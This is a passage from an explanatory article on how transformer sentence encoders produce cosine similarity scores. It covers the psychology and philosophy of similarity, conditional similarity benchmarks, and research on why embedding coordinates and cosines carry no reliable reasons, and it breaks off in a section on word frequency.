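# Explaining why a transformer-based sentence encoder judges two texts similar

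## How a sentence encoder turns two texts into one score

A sentence encoder is a neural network that converts a text into an embedding, which is a fixed-length vector, or list of numbers. To compare two texts, a program computes their embeddings and reduces them to one number, usually their cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher for texts that the encoder places closer together. Search engines use such scores to find documents that match a query in meaning even when they share few words with it. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025), a primer on the subject, also lists text classification, topic modelling and retrieval-augmented generation as uses of embeddings. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers from passages found by an embedding search.

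A user who sees a similarity score of 0.82 cannot tell from it which words or ideas in the two texts contributed to it. Research on this problem is young, and all of it starts from the steps that produce the score.

*Similar, but why?* (Opitz, Michail and colleagues, 2026) introduces a software toolkit for explaining similarity. It illustrates a small encoder, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, with the sentences "The kitten drinks milk" and "A cat slurps something". Like nearly all current sentence encoders, this one is a transformer, the type of network that also underlies large language models.

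### From words to contextual vectors

A tokeniser first splits each sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "milk" usually gets a token of its own, while a rarer one like "slurps" may come out in two or three pieces. The encoder holds one learned vector x for every token in the vocabulary, so "drinks" starts out with the same numbers in every text. The later steps take no account of word order by themselves, and the encoder therefore adds a second vector p that depends only on the token's position i:

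hᵢ = xᵢ + pᵢ

The original transformer fills the position vector p with sines and cosines of different frequencies. For a token at position i, entry 2k is sin(i / 10000^(2k/d)) and entry 2k + 1 is cos(i / 10000^(2k/d)), where d is the length of the vector (Xiao and Zhu, 2023, *Introduction to Transformers*). Many later encoders learn the position vectors instead.

The token vectors of one sentence, stacked as rows, form a matrix H. This matrix passes through a series of layers, twelve of them in all-MiniLM-L12-v2. Each layer begins with self-attention. It multiplies H by three learned matrices to get queries Q, keys K and values V, and then computes

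C = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The softmax turns each row of QKᵀ / √d into positive weights that add up to one. Row i of the result is then a weighted average of the value vectors of all tokens in the sentence:

cᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢₙvₙ

The numbers α are the attention weights. The new vector at the position of "drinks" includes information from "kitten" and "milk", in proportions that depend on the sentence. In practice, a layer runs several of these operations, called "heads", side by side on shorter vectors, joins their outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix.

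The layer then adds its own input back in and standardises the numbers, and a small feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately:

H′ = LNorm(C + H)

H_next = LNorm(FFN(H′) + H′)

LNorm, or layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. FFN, the feed-forward network, is usually two matrix multiplications with a step between them that sets negative numbers to zero. Only the attention step moves information between tokens.

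Xiao and Zhu call the last layer's output a contextual representation of the sequence, and the mixing that produces it is called contextualisation. Contextualisation lets an encoder give "drinks" one vector in the kitten sentence and another in "The drinks were cold". It also makes the encoder hard to explain, because after twelve rounds of mixing the vector at the position of "drinks" depends on the other words in the sentence as well.

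### Pooling and cosine similarity

The two sentences may have different numbers of tokens, and so different numbers of vectors. Pooling reduces each set to one embedding e, most often by averaging over the n tokens:

e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Some encoders take the largest value in each coordinate instead, or keep only the vector of a special token at the start of the text. Either way, the embedding has the same length for a four-word sentence as for a paragraph.

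The last step compares the two embeddings. Their dot product multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. Cosine similarity divides this sum by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, and the encoder turned the two sentences into a = (0.6, 0.8) and b = (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so dividing the dot product by their lengths changes nothing. The score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. If the encoder had produced (3, 4) for the first sentence, the dot product would be 4.8, but dividing by that vector's length of 5 would still give 0.96, because cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' directions.

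A real embedding has hundreds or thousands of coordinates (384 in all-MiniLM-L12-v2), and the sum has one term for each. These terms are easy to print, but they don't explain the score, because a single coordinate generally has no meaning that a person could name.

### Contrastive training

The learned matrices get their values from training. Most sentence encoders start as general language models and then go through contrastive training on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or a sentence and its translation. The procedure adjusts the weights so that the cosine of a matching pair rises relative to the cosine of pairs that do not match. For a text a, its partner p and a number of unrelated texts n₁, n₂ and so on, a common form of the quantity that training reduces is

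loss = −log [ exp(cos(a, p)/τ) / ( exp(cos(a, p)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(cos(a, nⱼ)/τ) ) ]

The temperature τ is a small constant such as 0.05. If the partner has a cosine of 0.80 and a single unrelated text has a cosine of 0.75, the fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Once training has lowered the unrelated text's cosine to 0.60, the fraction rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to about 0.02.

The loss depends only on differences between cosines, so a cosine of 0.7 can mean a close match in one encoder and a poor one in another. The loss also has no term for matches between individual words. In the toolkit paper, Opitz and colleagues make this point about multilingual encoders, which are trained on matching and non-matching pairs with no explicit word-level supervision. If an encoder matches "kitten" with "cat", it does so because that helped it rank whole texts correctly during training.

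### Bi-encoders and cross-encoders

A bi-encoder, or Siamese encoder, processes each text separately with the same weights and compares the two only by taking the cosine of their embeddings. A cross-encoder takes both texts joined into one sequence, so attention runs between the words of the two texts in every layer, and a small final layer outputs the score directly.

Cross-encoders tend to be more accurate than bi-encoders, but they require far more computation at scale. To compare every pair among 10,000 sentences, a bi-encoder runs 10,000 times, and fast dot products between the embeddings then give the scores. A cross-encoder runs once per pair, or 49,995,000 times. With a bi-encoder, a search service can also compute and store its document embeddings in advance. Many services therefore use a bi-encoder to retrieve a short list of candidates and a cross-encoder to rank them.

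The bi-encoder is fast, but it has to compress each text into one vector. The embedding of the kitten sentence is the same whatever the other text is, so it has to hold everything that any comparison might need. The explanation methods in the primer by Opitz and colleagues centre on models that encode the two texts separately.

### Scoring an encoder against human ratings

The standard test of a similarity score is semantic textual similarity (STS). Annotators rate sentence pairs, typically from 0 for unrelated to 5 for the same meaning, and researchers average the ratings for each pair. They then check whether the encoder's cosines put the pairs in the same order as the human ratings. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which for n pairs without ties is

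ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the pair's rank in the human list and its rank in the encoder's list. Say people rate four pairs 4.8, 3.5, 2.0 and 0.4, and the encoder gives them 0.91, 0.72, 0.78 and 0.55. The encoder has swapped the two middle pairs. The squared differences add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A perfect ordering gives 1 and a completely reversed one gives −1.

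Because the test only compares rankings, an encoder whose cosines all lie between 0.7 and 0.95 can still get a perfect score. For the same reason, the test doesn't show why an encoder ranked the pairs correctly. If the pairs with closer meanings also happen to share more words, a model that did little more than count shared words would do well.

### Who needs reasons

Search in law and medicine is the usual example, and Opitz and colleagues use it in the toolkit paper. A lawyer or doctor who relies on what a system returned may have to defend that choice, and may never learn of the precedent or study that the system ranked too low. In everyday work, when an encoder ranks a wrong document first, developers want to know whether it matched the topic, a shared name or a turn of phrase, or whether it missed a "not". The answer is hard to state because "similar" covers several relations between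 texts.

The toolkit paper also predicts that new AI laws will increase the demand, and mentions a "right to explanation" in the European Union's AI Act. That right, set out in Article 86, is narrower than the phrase suggests. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's online text of the provision, it applies when an organisation makes a decision about a person based on output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes systems for credit scoring, recruitment and certain court uses, but Article 86 excludes those in point 2, on critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or similarly serious effects on the person, who must consider them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Union or national law can make exceptions to the right, and Article 86 applies only where other Union law does not already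 provide it.

The person can demand an account of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, but the wording does not require a breakdown of a similarity score. If a recruiter rejects an applicant because an encoder placed the CV far from the job advertisement, that is close to the kind of case the article addresses. Showing a lawyer a list of search results is not close to such a case, at least by itself. The AI Act Service Desk does count a tool that drafts small-claims decisions among the Annex III systems, but the reason it gives is that the tool assists a judicial authority.

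Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", kept that date but postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Section 1 contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and the Article 86 right depends on that classification, so the right will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. Even then, many older systems will not be covered. Under the amended Article 111, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after 2 December 2027, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

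### What counts as an explanation

Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what the model computed. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) treats faithfulness as a question of how accurately the explanation matches the model's actual reasoning. Suppose a diagram links "kitten" to "cat" and "drinks" to "slurps", but the encoder's score rested mainly on both texts being short statements in the present tense. The diagram would be plausible but unfaithful. An explanation that gives a large share of the score to a full stop seems implausible, but it may accurately describe a strange model. Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible by looking at it, but they have to test the model to find out whether it is faithful.

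Explanations can be post hoc or built into the model. A post-hoc method explains a finished model that wasn't built to be readable. An inherently interpretable model computes its score from parts that people can read. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) describes such models more generally as ones people can understand from their structure, without a separate explanation method. The toolkit of Opitz and colleagues contains both kinds. One post-hoc module divides each score from an off-the-shelf encoder among pairs of words. Another module retrains an encoder so that separate stretches of the embedding represent separate aspects of meaning, such as the named entities in a text. The retrained encoder produces its explanation along with the score, with no extra computation, but somebody has to choose the aspects, train the encoder, and keep its scores close to those of a strong ordinary encoder.

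### Why two inputs make it harder

Most methods for explaining neural networks deal with one input and one prediction. For example, when a classifier labels a film review as positive, the method scores how much each word contributed to that label. A similarity score doesn't fit this scheme because it depends on how two inputs interact.

How much a coordinate of one text's vector adds to or subtracts from the score depends on the other text. In the two-coordinate example, the first coordinate of a = (0.6, 0.8) adds 0.48 when the other text is b = (0.8, 0.6). If c = (−0.8, 0.6) replaces b, the same coordinate subtracts 0.48, and the total score is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Words behave in the same way. For example, "kitten" should bring the first sentence closer to "A cat slurps something" and take it further from "The puppy drinks milk".

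In their primer, Opitz and colleagues trace the difficulty to the multiplication of the two embeddings. They conclude that a method must divide the score among pairs of features, one from each text, rather than credit features individually. This makes explanations large, since two four-word sentences give 16 word pairs and two paragraphs of a hundred words each give 10,000.

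## What people mean when they call two texts similar

A method that divides a similarity score among word pairs relies on the score measuring something definite. But people use "similar" for several relations, and philosophers and psychologists argued about whether the word has a meaning of its own long before sentence encoders existed.

### Goodman's objection

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the best-known case against similarity in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1970; French translation, Goodman, 2020). He argues, among other things, that similarity can't be defined as having properties in common. Any two things share some property, so if one shared property were enough, everything would be similar to everything else. If similar things had to share all their properties, no two things would be similar.

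Counting shared properties doesn't show which things are more similar. Goodman treats a property as the set of things that have it, so every pair of things shares the same number of properties. In a universe of n things, a set that contains both a and b can include or leave out each of the other n − 2 things, which gives 2ⁿ⁻² such sets. If there are only three things, any two of them share exactly two properties, because they both belong to the set of those two things and to the set of all three.

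This argument counts every set as a property, even one that consists of a teapot and the planet Mars. A defender of similarity can reply that only important properties should count, but Goodman answers that importance changes with the person and the occasion. At an airport, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about their destination and ownership. He also imagines two glasses of colourless liquid and one of bright red liquid. The colourless ones look most alike, but a thirsty person would group one of them with the red one, because both hold water, the red one with vegetable dye added, while the other colourless glass holds hydrochloric acid.

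Saying how two things are similar removes the ambiguity. For Goodman, it also makes the word "similar" unnecessary, because "these bags are similar in weighing 20 kilos" only means that both bags weigh 20 kilos. He compares "is similar to" to a blank that speakers must fill in each time. In ordinary conversation the context usually fills the blank, so he doesn't ask people to stop using the phrase. A cosine of 0.82 between two texts comes without any context to show how they are similar.

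### Tversky's feature model

In the 1970s, most psychological theories of similarity represented things as points in a space, with similar things close together. Sentence encoders do much the same. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky questioned three assumptions behind such models: that everything is equally similar to itself, that *a* is as similar to *b* as *b* is to *a*, and that the distance from *a* to *c* is never greater than the distance from *a* to *b* plus the distance from *b* to *c*.

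Cosine similarity has all of these assumptions built in. Every text has a cosine of 1 with itself, swapping two texts doesn't change their cosine, and the angles between embeddings obey the triangle inequality. Tversky's counterexample to the triangle inequality is that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. If an encoder gave the first two pairs a cosine of 0.9 each, the cosine of Jamaica and Russia would be at least 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62.

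Tversky proposed comparing sets of features instead. If A and B are the features of a and b, his "contrast model" gives their similarity as

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

The set A ∩ B contains the features that a and b share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and the weights θ, α and β depend on the task. When people judge how similar a is to b, Tversky expects them to focus on a, which makes α larger than β.

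Suppose North Korea and China share features worth 4, North Korea has other features worth 1, and China, the more prominent country, has others worth 5. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 4 − 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 4 − 2.5 − 0.2 = 1.3.

Tversky tested this prediction on Israeli students with 21 pairs of countries. He asked 69 of them to choose between the two orders for stating each similarity, and for every pair most made the less prominent country the subject. For instance, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two more groups, each of 77 students, rated the similarity of the countries on a 20-point scale, with the order of each pair reversed between the groups. Average ratings were significantly higher when the less prominent country was the subject. Tversky still considered symmetry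 a useful approximation in many contexts.

He also checked whether features predict similarity ratings. One group of people listed the features of 12 vehicles, such as a bus and a sled, and another rated the similarity of all 66 pairs. The ratings correlated at 0.68 with the number of features the two vehicles shared and at −0.36 with the number that only one of the two had.

The contrast model gives a precise formula for similarity, but similarity still depends on context. Tversky wrote that people first pick out a limited list of features relevant to the task, and the formula applies only after that.

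### How comparison supplies the respects

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, take Goodman's objection seriously, but argue that the act of comparing two things largely determines the respects in which they are similar. They cite an experiment in which Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% picked Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% picked Sweden and 60% picked Hungary. Including Poland drew attention to political systems, since Poland and Hungary were then communist, while including Norway drew attention to geography. Tversky could predict this change from how other people sorted the same countries into groups.

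Medin and colleagues found that what a drawing was compared with influenced which features people saw in it. They showed 24 students ambiguous drawings, such as a shape that could be seen as having either three or four prongs, each next to an unambiguous drawing. The students listed what the two drawings shared and how they differed. On average, 15.75 descriptions of an ambiguous drawing fitted the interpretation suggested by the unambiguous one, and 4.86 fitted the opposite interpretation.

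In another experiment, students rated the similarity of words on a scale from 1 to 9. They gave "black" and "white" an average of 2.2 when they saw only those two words, but 4.0 when they compared "black" with both "white" and "red". The rating for "black" and "red" rose much less, from 4.2 to 4.9. In separate pairs, students rated "sunrise" as more similar to "sunbeam" (5.2) than to "sunset" (4.6), but when all three words appeared together, "sunset" got 6.4 and "sunbeam" 5.7. Medin and colleagues suggest that two opposites on their own draw attention to the one dimension on which they differ, and that a third word brings out what they share, though they call the precise interpretation uncertain.

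They also argue that the word "similar" still adds meaning after the respects have been named. Most judgements of similarity involve many properties, and a list of those properties doesn't explain how people combine them into one judgement. Saying in general that two bags are similar also leads listeners to expect them to have further things in common, while saying "both bags weigh 20 kilos" does not.

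This is a good defence of similarity as a subject for psychology. It helps less with a bi-encoder, because the other text cannot change an embedding the way a partner drawing changed the number of prongs people saw. The cosine between "black" and "white" also stays the same whether or not "red" is in the list of candidates. A cross-encoder could in principle adapt its reading of one text to the other. The experiments used drawings, single words and country names, so they didn't measure how large these effects are for whole sentences.

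### Similarity, relatedness, paraphrase, entailment and relevance

With texts, some of the possible respects have established names. In their primer, Opitz and colleagues warn that a score may mix semantic similarity with relatedness, paraphrase and relevance, or may mainly reflect shared tokens. They discuss entailment as well. The differences show up in a pair such as "A vet vaccinated the kitten on Monday" and "Someone vaccinated an animal":

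| Relation | What it concerns | Judgement for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | How much of their meaning the texts share | Medium: the same kind of event, with most details missing from one text |
| Relatedness | How closely the things they describe are connected | High |
| Paraphrase | Whether the texts mean the same | No |
| Entailment | Whether one text must be true if the other is | Yes from the vet sentence to the general one, no in the other direction |
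| Topical relevance | Whether a text is about what somebody is searching for | For a search on cat health, the vet sentence is relevant and the general one hardly is |

Two things can be related without being similar, like a vet and a kitten. Likewise, "The kitten's owner paid the vet" is related to the vet sentence but describes a different event. Opitz and colleagues, who note in the toolkit paper that people often treat similarity and relatedness as equivalent, use the STS benchmark to study similarity and a separate dataset, SICK, to study relatedness. They find that partly different changes in meaning affect the two sets of human ratings.

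Entailment raises another difficulty. Because cosine similarity is symmetric, it cannot express that the vet sentence implies the general one but not the reverse.

### Ratings from 0 to 5 and links between segments

The STS scale covers several of these relations. Between its two ends, a 4 means that the sentences differ in unimportant details, a 3 that important information differs or is missing, a 2 that they share only some details, and a 1 that they share only a topic. Near the top, annotators are therefore judging how close the sentences are to being paraphrases, and near the bottom, whether they share a topic. In a 2024 analysis cited in the primer, Ponwitayarat and colleagues concluded that one continuous range was not expressive enough for the STS data and split it into an upper and a lower range.

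In Interpretable STS, a dataset that Lopez-Gazpio and colleagues described in 2017, annotators divide both sentences into short segments, link the segments that correspond, and give each link a label and a score. The labels record whether the two segments are equivalent, opposite, similar or only related, or whether one is more specific than the other. In the vaccination pair, "vaccinated" would have an equivalent partner, "the kitten" would be more specific than "an animal", and "on Monday" would have no partner. These annotations show where two sentences agree and differ, but not how much each link should count towards the overall rating.

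### Conditional similarity

*C-STS* (Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues, 2023) specifies the respect in which two sentences are compared, which Goodman found missing. Annotators rate the similarity of each pair from 1 to 5 under a stated condition. One pair is "A windsurfer skims the water with his outstretched hand" and "The surfer is riding a wave with a mountain in the background". It gets a 5 for "the base of the object", since both people stand on a similar board, and a 1 for "the way the object is propelled".

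The paper describes an ordinary STS rating as a weighted average over such conditions:

sim(s₁, s₂) = w₁ sim₁(s₁, s₂) + w₂ sim₂(s₁, s₂) + …, where the weights add up to 1

Annotators choose the weights without writing them down. If these two conditions were the only ones, an annotator who gave the board a weight of 0.7 would rate the surfing pair 3.8, and one who gave it 0.3 would rate it 2.2. The dataset would record the average, 3.0, which neither annotator gave.

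To build the dataset, Deshpande and colleagues took captions of images that an image encoder had found similar. They removed pairs whose captions shared too many words or had too little in common, because they wanted pairs whose overall similarity was ambiguous. The dataset therefore can't show how often ordinary sentence pairs are ambiguous. Crowd workers from a pool of 271 who had passed a test wrote one condition that made each pair similar and one that made it dissimilar. Other workers then checked the conditions and gave the ratings. After quality control, 18,908 examples remained. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 on a sample of 100 examples with three ratings each.

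Existing encoders did very badly on this task. The large version of SimCSE, a contrastively trained encoder, had a Spearman correlation with human ratings of 88.1 (100 is perfect) on the ordinary STS benchmark. On conditional STS it had only 1.9, even though its input included the condition. Each pair appears with one condition that makes it similar and one that makes it dissimilar, so an encoder that largely ignores the condition gives both examples nearly the same score. Training on the new data raised its correlation to 47.5, the best result in the paper. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, reached 43.6 with instructions and a few examples.

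Part of the problem was in the labels. Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, had four trained annotators rate the 2,834 validation examples again, and 55% of the labels changed. In some cases the condition didn't suit a five-point scale. Two sentences that each mention one tennis player had a 3 for "number of people", which the new annotators changed to a 5. Other conditions were vague, such as "the table", or left annotators to guess how much to infer from the text. The annotators also threw out 214 examples as invalid, including one where the condition was the colour of two cats but one sentence gave no colour. Not every changed label had been a mistake, because the new annotators followed additional rules, such as using only 1, 3 and 5 for yes-or-no conditions.

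The old and new labels correlated at only 49.2, so a model that reproduced the new labels perfectly would have scored 49.2 against the old ones on these examples. A score like SimCSE's 47.5 is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles conditions.

Tu and colleagues also turned each condition into a question, had GPT-3.5 answer it for both sentences, and computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two short answers. These similarities correlated more strongly with the new labels (55.4) than the original human ratings did. The approach still had trouble with opposite answers, such as "No meat" and "Meat included", because their embeddings can be close together.

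In *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) used language models to correct the conditions and ratings in the training data. Training a model on the corrected data improved its Spearman correlation by 5.4%, a statistically significant gain. They still describe the lack of large, accurately labelled datasets as an obstacle to progress. Using language models for correction makes such datasets cheaper to produce, but the labels then partly reflect how a language model rates similarity.

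### What mixed training does to a score

Contrastive training applies the same loss to matching pairs that belong together for different reasons. A question and its answer are relevant to each other but seldom paraphrases, while a sentence and its translation should mean the same thing.

A trained encoder's score may therefore combine several relations, much as an annotator's overall rating combines several conditions. Training sets the balance between these relations, but nobody records it. The comparison with the C-STS formula is loose because the formula assumes separate aspects, whereas an ordinary encoder need not keep topic, entailment and paraphrase in separate parts of its embedding.

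If such an encoder gives the vaccination pair a score of 0.82, the shared topic, the repeated verb and the link between "kitten" and "animal" may all have raised the score, while the missing day may have lowered it. "They are about the same topic" and "they describe the same kind of event" could then both be true, but neither alone would explain the score.

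## Why the numbers in an embedding carry no reasons

A cosine score is a sum of terms whose sizes depend on the choice of axes, even though that choice has no effect on the score. The largest terms therefore can't be taken as the reasons for the score.

### Rotating the embeddings

Take any matrix R with RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Such matrices rotate or reflect the whole space. If a program multiplies every embedding by the same R, the dot product of two new embeddings is

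(Ra) · (Rb) = aᵀRᵀRb = aᵀb = a · b

Setting b = a shows that lengths stay the same too, and so does every cosine.

The vectors a = (0.6, 0.8) and b = (0.8, 0.6) from the earlier example have a cosine of 0.96. A rotation by 45 degrees turns (x, y) into ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2), with this result:

| | a | b | First product | Second product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
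| Rotated | (−0.14, 0.99) | (0.14, 0.99) | −0.02 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Before the rotation, the two coordinates seem to matter equally. Afterwards, the second seems to account for the whole score and the first seems to lower it slightly. Depending on the angle of rotation, the first coordinate's contribution can be anything from −0.02 to 0.98.

The contrastive loss depends on the embeddings only through their cosines, which stay the same when every embedding is rotated in the same way. An encoder and its rotated copy therefore have the same loss, retrieve the same documents and correlate equally well with human ratings. If one coordinate of the original happened to track whether a text is about animals, the copy could spread that information over all 384 coordinates without changing the loss. So the loss does not favor aligning a nameable property with a single coordinate.

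### What can make a coordinate special

Other parts of training do treat the axes differently from other directions. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that in a language model with 200 million parameters, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that sometimes took extreme values. When the researchers applied a random rotation to the same vectors, the new coordinates looked like random directions. The original coordinates should have looked that way too, because a transformer's layers read and update each token's vector through learned matrices, which could compensate for any rotation.

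Layer normalisation was one possible cause, because it gives each coordinate its own learned scale. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike, and the extreme values remained. They also ruled out rounding errors. The remaining candidate was Adam, a widely used optimiser (the rule that turns the loss into changes to the weights). Adam divides each weight's change by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. Under plain gradient descent, a rotated model stays a rotated copy of the original throughout training, but Adam's separate scaling of each weight breaks this symmetry.

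Elhage and colleagues only tentatively attributed the special coordinates to Adam, but later experiments support them. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that the coordinates disappeared when a small language model was trained with stochastic gradient descent instead. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of small transformers on modular addition. The two models in each pair initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. They stayed equivalent up to rounding error under gradient descent, but diverged at the first update under Adam, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention weights were 56% apart.

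None of these experiments used sentence encoders, though most sentence encoders start out as language models of this kind. The experiments show that some coordinates behave unusually, but not that those coordinates have a meaning. Methods such as independent component analysis and sparse autoencoders therefore search for directions that people can interpret, instead of trying to interpret the individual coordinates.

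### How a cosine can be arbitrary

Rotations change the coordinates but leave the cosine alone. Some ways of training leave more freedom than that, as Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They analyse linear models of the kind that recommend films. Let X be a table with a row for each user and a column for each film. The model learns two matrices, A and B, so that XABᵀ comes close to X. Each row of XA is a user's embedding, each row of B is a film's embedding, and their dot product predicts the user's interest in the film. One common training objective is to minimise

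‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

where the first term is the prediction error and the other is a regularisation penalty that keeps the numbers small. A and B appear only in the product ABᵀ. For any diagonal matrix D without zeros on its diagonal, replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ gives

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ

The predictions and the penalty stay the same, but D stretches some coordinates of the film embeddings and shrinks others, which changes the angles between the embeddings.

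Suppose a user has the embedding (3, 2) and two films have (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions are 5 and 1, and the cosine between the films is 0. If we divide the user's first coordinate by 3 and multiply the films' first coordinates by 3, the user becomes (1, 2) and the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1). The predictions are still 5 and 1, but the cosine is now (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Nothing in the data or the objective gives a reason to prefer one cosine over the other.

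When the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are films, Steck and colleagues found a permitted rescaling that gives every pair of different films a cosine of exactly 0. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, three reasonable rescalings produced very different patterns of similarity.

A different penalty, λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²), removes this freedom to rescale. It applies to the user and film embeddings separately, so rescaling them changes its value. The cosines are then unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

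They prove their results only for linear models but expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems. Nielsen and Grivas, in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, prove a related result for softmax classifiers, which include language models that predict the next token. Such a model has one vector for each label, and adding the same vector to all of them changes their cosines without changing the model's probabilities. For any two labels, one can build a model with identical probabilities in which their vectors have a cosine of 1, and another in which the cosine is −1.

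### Encoders trained on cosine

The rescaling argument does not apply to most sentence encoders. Their loss contains cosines, so a rescaling that changed the cosines would generally change the loss too. A bi-encoder also uses the same weights for both texts, so it cannot stretch a coordinate in one embedding and shrink it in the other to compensate.

Bouhsine (2026) objects in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that Steck and colleagues blame cosine for a fault in the training objective. He argues that scaling embeddings to length one during training removes the freedom to stretch them arbitrarily, while scaling them afterwards comes too late, because the stretching has already changed their directions. He concedes that the warning holds for recommender systems trained on dot products and for any model whose embeddings are scaled to length one only after training. The disagreement is fairly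 small, since Steck and colleagues suggest training on cosine as a remedy and also wrote that cosine similarity itself was not the underlying cause.

Bouhsine's proof is about whether rescaling can change the cosines. It doesn't establish his further claim that the scores of encoders trained this way "reflect genuine semantic relationships", because a cosine that training fully determines may still reflect shared words or sentence length.

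### Crowded embeddings

Embeddings can crowd into a narrow cone, so that even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. Researchers call this anisotropy. A single large coordinate shared by all the embeddings is enough to cause it. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0, but if both vectors get a third coordinate of 10, their cosine rises to 100/101, or about 0.99.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributed to the average cosine between random pairs of Wikipedia tokens in four language models. In the later layers, one to three coordinates usually dominated. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied about 99% of the average. Such coordinates also controlled which pairs looked similar. After the researchers removed one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 2.8% of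 the variance in the old ones.

The coordinates that dominated the cosine did not dominate the models' predictions, and they correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation. Timkey and van Schijndel largely corrected the problem by standardising each coordinate (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation). Cosines then matched human judgements of word similarity more closely.

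Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, asked when cosine is a good choice for comparing whole sentences. Parupudi tested 19 encoders, with 22 million to 7 billion parameters, on seven datasets of sentence pairs, and compared cosine with 18 other measures that need no training. These included measures that add up the absolute differences between coordinates and measures that compare only the coordinates' rank order. Parupudi classed an encoder as crowded if a single coordinate held more than 1% of its embeddings' total variance.

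On the ten well-spread encoders, the best alternative improved the Spearman correlation with the datasets' labels by only 0.001 on average. On the nine crowded ones, it improved the correlation by 0.055, from a low 0.324. The gain tended to be larger when the top coordinate held a larger share of the variance, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Rotating the embeddings would change that share, but the share along the direction of greatest variance, which rotation doesn't change, predicted the gain almost as well.

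Parupudi then removed the ten directions with the most variance. On the crowded encoders, cosine's correlation rose to 0.417 and the alternatives' advantage over it fell by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%. This is good evidence that the dominant directions cause cosine's disadvantage, although removing them also removes whatever else they encode. On the well-spread encoders, removing the ten highest-variance directions made cosine slightly worse.

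Most of the crowded encoders were plain language models, and most of the well-spread ones had gone through contrastive training. E5-Mistral was trained on cosine similarity but was still crowded. The texts in the datasets were short and mostly English.

Cosine ranks pairs well when embeddings are well spread in this sense, but the spread doesn't determine the scale of the scores. The average cosine for random pairs was 0.02 with all-MiniLM-L12 and 0.70 with E5-large, yet both models' embeddings count as well spread in the study. The variance measure doesn't reflect this difference because an offset shared by all the embeddings doesn't change their variance.

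### The effect of word frequency

Even within one model, the same cosine can mean different things for common and rare words. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used pairs of sentences that share a word, in either the same sense or different senses. They compared the word's contextual vectors from BERT, a widely used language model, and counted the word as having the same meaning in both sentences if the cosine reached 0.8, the cut-off that worked best on the training data.

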